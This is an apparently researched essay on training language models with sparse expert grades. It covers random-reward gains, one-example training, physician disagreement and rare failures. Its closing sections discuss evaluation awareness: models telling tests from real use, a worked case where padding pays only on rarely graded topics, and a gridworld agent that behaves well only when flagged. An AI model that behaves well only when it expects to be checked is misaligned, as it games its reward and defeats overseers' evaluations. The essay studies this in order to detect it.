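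Wu and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Math-7B is mostly recalling the MATH-500 test from memory. Given the first 60% of a problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, neither model reproduced any problems. They then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of Qwen's internal layers, also starts from the hypothesis that such training activates stored answers.

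Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used synthetic arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo-2 that its developers saved during pretraining. The results below are average gains in percentage points.

| Version of the model | Accuracy before training | Gain from correct rewards | Gain from random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
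| Early in pretraining | | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of general pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Shortly after a switch to more selective, task-focused data | 13.5% | | 26.8 |

The last gain came from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from that later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, so a small change in the starting model can reverse the result.

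Mao and colleagues also trained two versions on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. Because both trained on the same responses, differences in how many were correct can't explain this gap. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but without the instruction no run got above 23%.

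*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, considers the cause of gains from uninformative rewards an open question because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. A developer can measure the gain without knowing its cause.

### One reference answer and a million grades

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem. Training on 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score, which seems to show that almost no labels are needed.

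At each step, the model wrote 1,024 responses to the problem, and a program compared each one with the same reference answer. After 1,400 steps, the program had graded about 1.4 million responses, 700 times as many as the physicians could grade. The researchers found their best problems by training on all 1,209 labeled problems and ranking them by how much the model's success rate varied. Most of the problems they tried raised accuracy by about 30 points or more, so this selection mattered less than one might expect.

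They also changed the accepted answer to a problem about wind pressure on a sail. The scores below are each run's best.

| Answer that earned a reward | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12.8, the answer in the dataset | 74.8% |
| 12.7, which is more accurate | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| 929725, which the model practically never gives | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a term that encourages varied output | 63.4% |

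When the required answer was 929725, almost no response earned a reward, so nearly all advantages were zero. Accuracy still rose by 28.4 points, compared with 38.8 points when the dataset's answer earned the reward. So most of the improvement didn't depend on rewarding the right answer. The plausible wrong answer did more harm than the absurd one because the model could earn rewards for giving it.

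Part of the gain came from correcting the format of the model's answers. In one example, the untrained model copied out the question, repeated a meaningless word and never gave a final answer. Wang and colleagues also attribute much of the improvement from training on the full set of problems to format fixes, although training on some single problems produced gains beyond those fixes.

The method helped other models less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 17.5% to 19.0% after training on one problem, and to 19.8% after training on all 1,209. When Shao and colleagues tried one-problem training on ten base models, it worked consistently on Qwen models but had little effect on most others. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology.

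It is encouraging for the physicians that a few questions may be enough to bring out a skill the model already has. But the experiments provide little evidence about how many individual responses need a grade, because one label supplied more than a million grades.

### Offline agents that learn from wrong rewards

A similar problem exists in offline reinforcement learning for control, where an agent learns only from a fixed record of earlier behaviour. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On a hopping-robot task, the resulting agents often did much better than the recorded behaviour, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. The researchers report similar effects with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

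Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic about actions that could lead outside the recorded data. In effect, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to staying within the recorded data}$$

where $V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}$ is the expected long-run total of whatever rewards the dataset contains, right or wrong. If every way of staying within the data is good, it makes little difference which rewards the agent maximises.

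Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid with a key and lava. Recording stops early when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The longest records therefore lead to the key. A pessimistic agent prefers long records because it assumes the worst about what happens after a short one ends, so it learns to reach the key under all three kinds of wrong reward. A language model under a KL penalty is in a loosely similar position, since the penalty keeps it close to behaviour that pretraining has made sensible.

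An offline agent that does well with 90% of its rewards hidden may therefore do just as well with all of them hidden. To show that the agent tolerates missing rewards, an experimenter also has to show that it fails when trained on wrong rewards. Li and colleagues recommend running this test routinely.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the control experiments described earlier, because those agents collected their own data as they learned. Gangwani and colleagues' results also provide a partial check, since their walking robot did very badly when the whole reward came at the end. It therefore didn't learn to walk well without rewards the algorithm could use.

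### The control arms

Let $S_p$ be the score after training at grading rate *p*, $S_1$ the score when experts grade everything, and $S_0$ the score before training. A natural measure of success is the share of the full gain that remains at the lower rate:

$$\frac{S_p-S_0}{S_1-S_0}$$

This credits the grades with everything that happened during training. A better measure replaces $S_0$ with $S_r$, the score after the same training with random grades:

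$$\frac{S_p-S_r}{S_1-S_r}$$

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, $S_0$ is 49.4, $S_r$ is 70.8 and $S_1$ is 78.5. Suppose training with a 2% grading rate reached 72.0. The first measure would be 78%, which looks excellent, but the second would be 16%. The second measure is also much more sensitive to noise, because the scores for random and full grading differ by only 7.7 points. With 500 test problems, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points.

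For a random-reward run in the medical case, the developer would repeat the original training run but give the sampled 2% of answers grades drawn at random from the physicians' real ones. All other settings, including the reward model and the number of steps, would stay the same. Christiano's cost score for this run is 100,000, about 5% of the original run's 2.1 million, because training needs no new grades. Physicians would still have to grade some of the final answers to measure their quality. One run isn't enough, because if half of all random-reward runs improve, as in Mao and colleagues' most responsive case, a single run will miss the effect half the time and three runs will all miss it one time in eight.

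The **format-only** arm rewards whatever a program can check without an expert, such as a complete ending or a suitable length. If it does as well as training with physicians' grades, the grades added little beyond what the program could check. The developer should also measure the model before training, using the best available prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template lowered Qwen's starting score, and that much of its apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template.

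It helps to test several base-model families, since a result on Qwen alone may depend on what that family learned in pretraining. Testing different sizes of one model doesn't solve this, because they usually share much of their training data.

If 1% of an untrained model's answers are good, 2,000 random grades would include only about 20 good answers at the start, compared with 1,000 at a 50% success rate. Such a task is therefore a much harder test of a low grading rate. A low starting score doesn't guarantee that the skill is missing, however, so the random-reward arm is needed here too. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both started at 3.5%, but after the same training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

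### Which controls the partial-label studies ran

The main comparisons in the TraPO, GeoMin and CARE studies include training on the model's own votes without any labels, but not training on random or format-only rewards. The votes-only arm is still a strong control for whether labels help, since it shows how well the model performs without them.

All three studies used Qwen models in those comparisons. TraPO used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model that improved with random rewards. Its six mathematics tests include MATH-500 and AIME 2024, on which Wu and colleagues found signs of memorisation. TraPO also used AIME 2025 and three tests outside mathematics, so memorisation is less likely to explain the whole result.

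The CARE study provides the best evidence that labels mattered, because it included logic puzzles on which the untrained models were weak and votes alone fell far short of CARE. Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task is similarly convincing, because almost no responses were fully correct until audits supplied reliable labels.

TraPO's grid of label rates is harder to interpret. Scores fell only a little at low rates, either because a few labels were enough or because most of the improvement on this model didn't depend on correct labels. Repeating the grid with random reference answers in place of the real ones would help distinguish these explanations.

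## What a small sample of expert grades can miss

A training run with random grades can show whether the physicians' grades had an effect, but not whether those grades were right. This isn't a concern in most control tasks and games, where a visible reward is exact, but a physician's grade is an opinion that another physician may not share. A small sample of grades may also include none of the worst answers, and if the sampling is uneven, the model may be able to predict which answers are likely to be graded.

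### How often experts agree

HealthBench has the largest public record of physicians grading the same answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a written criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, nearly all graded by two physicians. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs.

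Physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two people who said yes at random that often would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, makes this comparison:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. HealthBench's overall rates give a kappa of about 0.36.

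Experts agree more when the question has a definite answer that they can see. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged short answers to exam-style questions with a reference answer on the screen. Their average kappa was 0.61, but they agreed only weakly on how difficult the questions were. Four experts who graded operational plans for *MA-Bench* (2026) had a kappa of 0.42 and split two against two on 26 of 190 items. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, agreement between two experts ranged from 0.80 to 0.40 depending on which quality of the response they judged.

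Comparisons of long pieces of work are harder still. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI models' work with a human expert's on tasks such as legal documents and financial forecasts. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Graders who flipped a coin and never called a tie would agree 50% of the time. Experts who compared research reports for *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) agreed 58% of the time, though on only ten pairs. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators scored the same answers to business cases, and fewer than half of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, though that sample was also very small.

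Experts took over an hour on average to make a GDPval comparison. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes, about a quarter of the time a professional would need to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues put the labour cost of that grading at $86 and say that ordinary wages probably understate what such experienced people charge. At that rate, 2,000 grades would take about 3,600 hours and cost $172,000. Shorter material is much faster to grade. The median rating for *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether models anticipate what users need, took 241 seconds, so 2,000 grades would take about 134 hours. The median rating still took some 50 times as long as the contractors needed to compare two clips of a simulated robot.

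How often experts disagree can also change as the model improves. GDPval's graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a human's. In HealthBench, physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, partly because an answer counts as borderline when physicians split evenly on it. If training removes the obviously bad answers first, physicians may therefore face harder comparisons as the differences the model could learn from get smaller.

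### A new response or a second grade

A developer who worries about disagreement might have two physicians grade each answer. If their errors are random, this is usually a poor use of the second physician. Let σ² now stand for the variance of true quality between responses, without any grading error, and let τ² be the variance of the error in a single grade. With two grades to spend, the variance of the estimated average quality is

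$$\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{2}\ \text{ for two responses,}\qquad \sigma^2+\frac{\tau^2}{2}\ \text{ for one response graded twice.}$$

Both options halve the variance from grading error, but only the first also halves the variance from happening to pick an unusually good or bad response. Its total variance is therefore lower by σ²/2, however noisy the grades are.

HealthBench's figures allow a rough estimate of this advantage. If physicians would say yes to a case with probability *q*, two of them disagree with probability 2*q*(1−*q*), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. A disagreement rate of 22.5% therefore implies a τ² of about 0.11. The total variance of the verdicts is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.18, which leaves about 0.065 for σ². Grading two responses once each then gives a variance of 0.089, compared with 0.121 for grading one response twice.

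A second grade can pay off when responses are expensive. If writing a response costs *c* and grading it costs *k*, grading each response twice gives more precision for the money only when

$$\frac{c}{k} > \frac{2\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

By the HealthBench estimates, grading the same response more than once is worthwhile only if producing the response costs at least about 1.15 times as much as grading it. A paragraph of medical advice costs far less than that to generate, and the developer already has 98,000 ungraded answers to choose from. A long agent run might cost enough if an expert can check its final product quickly. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly concluded that, for image classifiers trained on crowd workers' labels, it is better to label many examples once when examples are cheap and labels are expensive, provided the workers are good enough.

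Disagreement between physicians also limits how much a reward model can save. It accounts for about 64% of the variance in HealthBench verdicts. At the earlier cost ratio of 1,000, even perfect predictions of the average physician's verdict would cut the cost of estimating the overall average by only about a third. A grade for a whole answer combines several judgements, so its error could be proportionally smaller.

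The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't if one physician grades many answers and is consistently lenient. In HealthBench, differences in leniency account for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, but they don't average out over answers graded by the same physician. If one physician gave 2,000 verdicts, their leniency would typically shift the average by 6.6 percentage points, while the uncertainty from everything else would be under one point. With 20 physicians, the typical shift falls to 1.5 points. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tests comparing AI systems need more raters once the analysis accounts for each rater's habits. On one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

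In training, leniency is easier to handle. If the developer assigns answers to physicians at random, they can subtract each physician's average from that physician's grades. It is harder to correct for a physician who is too strict about one kind of answer and too lenient about another. HealthBench doesn't show how common this is, because no physician judged the same case twice, and without repeats these consistent quirks look the same as momentary lapses. Borgohain and Mariathas call for a test of this kind. A developer could set aside a hundred or so grades for it, some from a second physician and some from the same physician weeks later, and use the rest for new answers.

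### Errors that experts share

Neither new answers nor second grades help with a mistake that most experts make. Write a grade as

$$r = q + b + e$$

where *q* is the answer's true quality, *b* is the part of the error that physicians have in common and *e* is the part that varies between them. Averaging more grades shrinks *e* and leaves *b* as it was. Suppose physicians reading quickly give an extra point to any answer that sounds confident. They will do so in 2,000 grades or in 200,000, and training will make the model sound more confident. Reweighting sampled grades by 1/*p* doesn't fix this either, since it reproduces what the physicians would have said about every answer, including the extra point.

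High agreement can hide such errors. The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study all saw the same reference answer, so a wrong reference could have led all of them to the same wrong verdict. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question was missing information or badly phrased, but in only 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. They may have agreed on the medically uncertain questions because the criteria asked for something easy to check, such as whether the answer admitted the uncertainty. They may also have agreed because they shared training and habits, and the agreement rate can't distinguish these explanations.

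*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for how many human reviews an evaluation needs, but the formula doesn't cover unreliable raters. The paper describes the use of human judgement as the gold standard in clinical evaluation as "a pragmatic choice rather than a settled fact". To find an error that the graders share, a developer needs evidence from outside the grades, such as a drug database that lists maximum doses, records of what happened to patients, or a slow review of a few answers by specialists with access to the literature. A simulated robot's reward function can also be badly designed, but the experiments on hidden rewards couldn't reveal this because they measured success by that same function.

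### Rare failures

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a dangerous error. The model writes 10,000 responses and experts grade a random 10%. They can expect to see one of the roughly ten failures, and the chance that they see none is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 37\%$$

The grading rate affects this result only because it determines the number of grades. A thousand grades have the same 37% chance of missing every failure whether they cover 10% of 10,000 responses or 1% of 100,000. The table gives the figures for the physicians, who graded 2,000 of 100,000 answers.

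| Share of answers that fail | Failures in the run | Expected among the graded | Chance that physicians see none | Grades needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 20 | Almost zero | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 14% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 30,000 |

Even when the sample includes a failure, one or two examples among 2,000 give a reward model little basis for detecting the next one, especially if it is about a different drug. In the 10,000-response example, counting each graded failure ten times gives an estimate of the total that is right on average, but the estimate from any one run is a multiple of 10, most likely 0 or 10. Rare failures are also hard to detect from the average grade. If a failure lowers the grade of one answer in 1,000 by 10 points, the average falls by 0.01 points. That is less than the standard error of the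 average, which is about 0.06 points for 1,000 grades with a standard deviation of 2.

Control tasks can provide plenty of evidence about rare failures even when most rewards are hidden, because training runs for so many steps. The simulated robots trained with 90% of their step rewards hidden took 5 million steps. If one step in 1,000 had carried a large penalty, about 500 of the 5,000 penalties would have been visible. If a language model failed at the same rate over 10,000 responses and experts graded 10% of them, they would see a failure about once. Success in the control experiments is therefore no evidence that a sample of expert grades would teach a model to avoid rare disasters.

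Serious failures aren't always that rare. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's, and about 3% of these failures were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures made up at most just under 2% of its work, a rate that a sample of 1,000 would easily reveal. However, in about 23% of the ratings, the expert judged that the model's deliverable was actually better than the human's, so a single expert's verdict is an unreliable basis for counting serious failures.

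Confirming failures is one of the few good uses for a second grade. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and physicians wrongly flag 1% of sound answers as dangerous. A sample of 1,000 graded answers will then contain about ten false alarms for every real failure, and training on these flags would mostly penalise sound answers. If a second physician checks the 11 flagged answers and makes independent mistakes at the same rate, about 0.1 false alarms remain. This takes only 11 extra grades, but it can't recover a failure that the first physician missed. If the first physician notices 80% of dangerous errors instead of all of them, the chance that a sample of 1,000 produces no correct flag rises from 37% to 45%.

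Choosing which responses to grade can help much more. Suppose a program flags 5% of the 10,000 responses, for instance for mentioning a dose, and these contain 80% of the failures. If experts grade all 500 flagged responses and a random 500 of the rest, they can expect to see about eight failures instead of one. The developer still needs the random half, because only it can include failures that the program misses. The developer then has to weight each grade according to the response's chance of selection, which now depends on information available to the model.

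### Whether the model can tell which answers get graded

If a computer draws the sample after the model has finished writing, and gives every answer the same chance, the model has nothing to act on. Let *z* be 1 for a graded answer and 0 for an ungraded one. Random selection means that

$$P(z=1\mid x,y)=p$$

for every prompt *x* and response *y*. Nothing in the prompt makes a grade more likely, and neither does anything the model writes. A model that wanted to be careful only when an expert was going to read its answer would have no way to do so.

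If the developer chooses which questions to grade before the model answers them, and sends those questions through a different system, they may reach the model with a different instruction or layout. Even when the developer chooses after the model has answered, uneven sampling can give the model clues. A hospital might have cardiologists available but no dermatologists, so that answers about the heart get graded and answers about the skin don't. Physicians may skip long answers, or privacy rules may exclude some users' conversations. The model can then estimate the chance of a grade from the topic, the length or the user. Length is the most troublesome of these because it is the only one the model controls, and writing a longer answer may make a grade less likely.

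A random sample can also become uneven after it is drawn. Philipp and colleagues let physicians abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge, and the physicians abstained more often on questions they considered difficult. If a developer drops those answers, difficult questions are graded less often than easy ones, even if the draw was random. Sending those answers to another physician would mostly prevent this.

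Clues matter only if training gives the model a reason to use them. If ungraded answers contribute nothing to training, the model isn't rewarded for doing badly on them, though it may not improve on them either. The danger is greater when something else, such as a reward model, scores the ungraded answers. Suppose the reward model predicts an 8 for padded answers that physicians would give a 4, and a physician's grade replaces the prediction when there is one. Padding then averages 6 on a topic where physicians grade half of the answers, and 7.96 on a topic where they grade 1%. If a plain answer scores 7 on both topics, the best policy is to write plainly on the first and pad on the second. Cloud and colleagues' naive gridworld agent learned something similar, avoiding the bad square only when it saw a flag. Dividing each correction to the predicted score by the answer's actual chance of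 being graded makes padding average 4 on both topics, provided that chance is never zero.

Language models seem able to detect differences of this kind. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activations of six open models distinguished test questions from real users' conversations better than chance. In the models whose earlier versions they could examine, the distinction was already present after pretraining. Part of the result may reflect differences in topic and style between the two sets of prompts. But when a developer samples responses unevenly, topic and style could themselves reveal how likely a response is to be graded. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, also cite work in which frontier models, when asked, identified evaluations well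 above chance.

A model that can tell the difference may not act on it, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would in the medical case. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which a model's awareness of an evaluation changed its behaviour, but also one in which adding or removing statements of that awareness had at most small effects on open models' answers. The gridworld agent was given an explicit flag in millions of episodes, whereas the medical model would have to infer a faint pattern from 2,000 grades. What it learns from graded answers about the heart will probably carry over to answers about the skin, because the same parameters produce both. None of these studies trained a model with expert grades on an uneven sample, so the question remains open.

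A developer could test directly whether a model learns to recognize when its answers are likely to be graded. The developer would add a harmless label, such as a made-up clinic name, to a random half of the training questions and grade answers to labelled questions ten times as often as the others. A second run would use the same labels and the same number of grades but ignore the labels when choosing which answers to grade. After training, both models would answer a new set of questions with and without the label, and physicians who can't see the label would grade the answers. If quality depends on the label only in the first run, that model has learned to distinguish answers that are likely to be graded. If an obvious label has no effect, less obvious clues, such as topic, are less of a worry, at least for that model and length of training.

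The test has to be based on the answers themselves, because a model may notice that it is being evaluated without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute found that one Claude model identified evaluations more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards, but brought them up less often unprompted. Donnelly and colleagues also trained a model to mark its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading a model's internal state, and none reliably predicted the mark.

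If grades have a standard deviation of 2 points and each answer is to a different question, such a test would need about 500 grades for each of the four combinations of run and label to reliably detect a half-point effect. That is 2,000 grades in total, as many as the physicians can give in the whole training run. Having the models answer the same questions with and without the label would reduce the number needed, since differences in difficulty between questions would cancel out.
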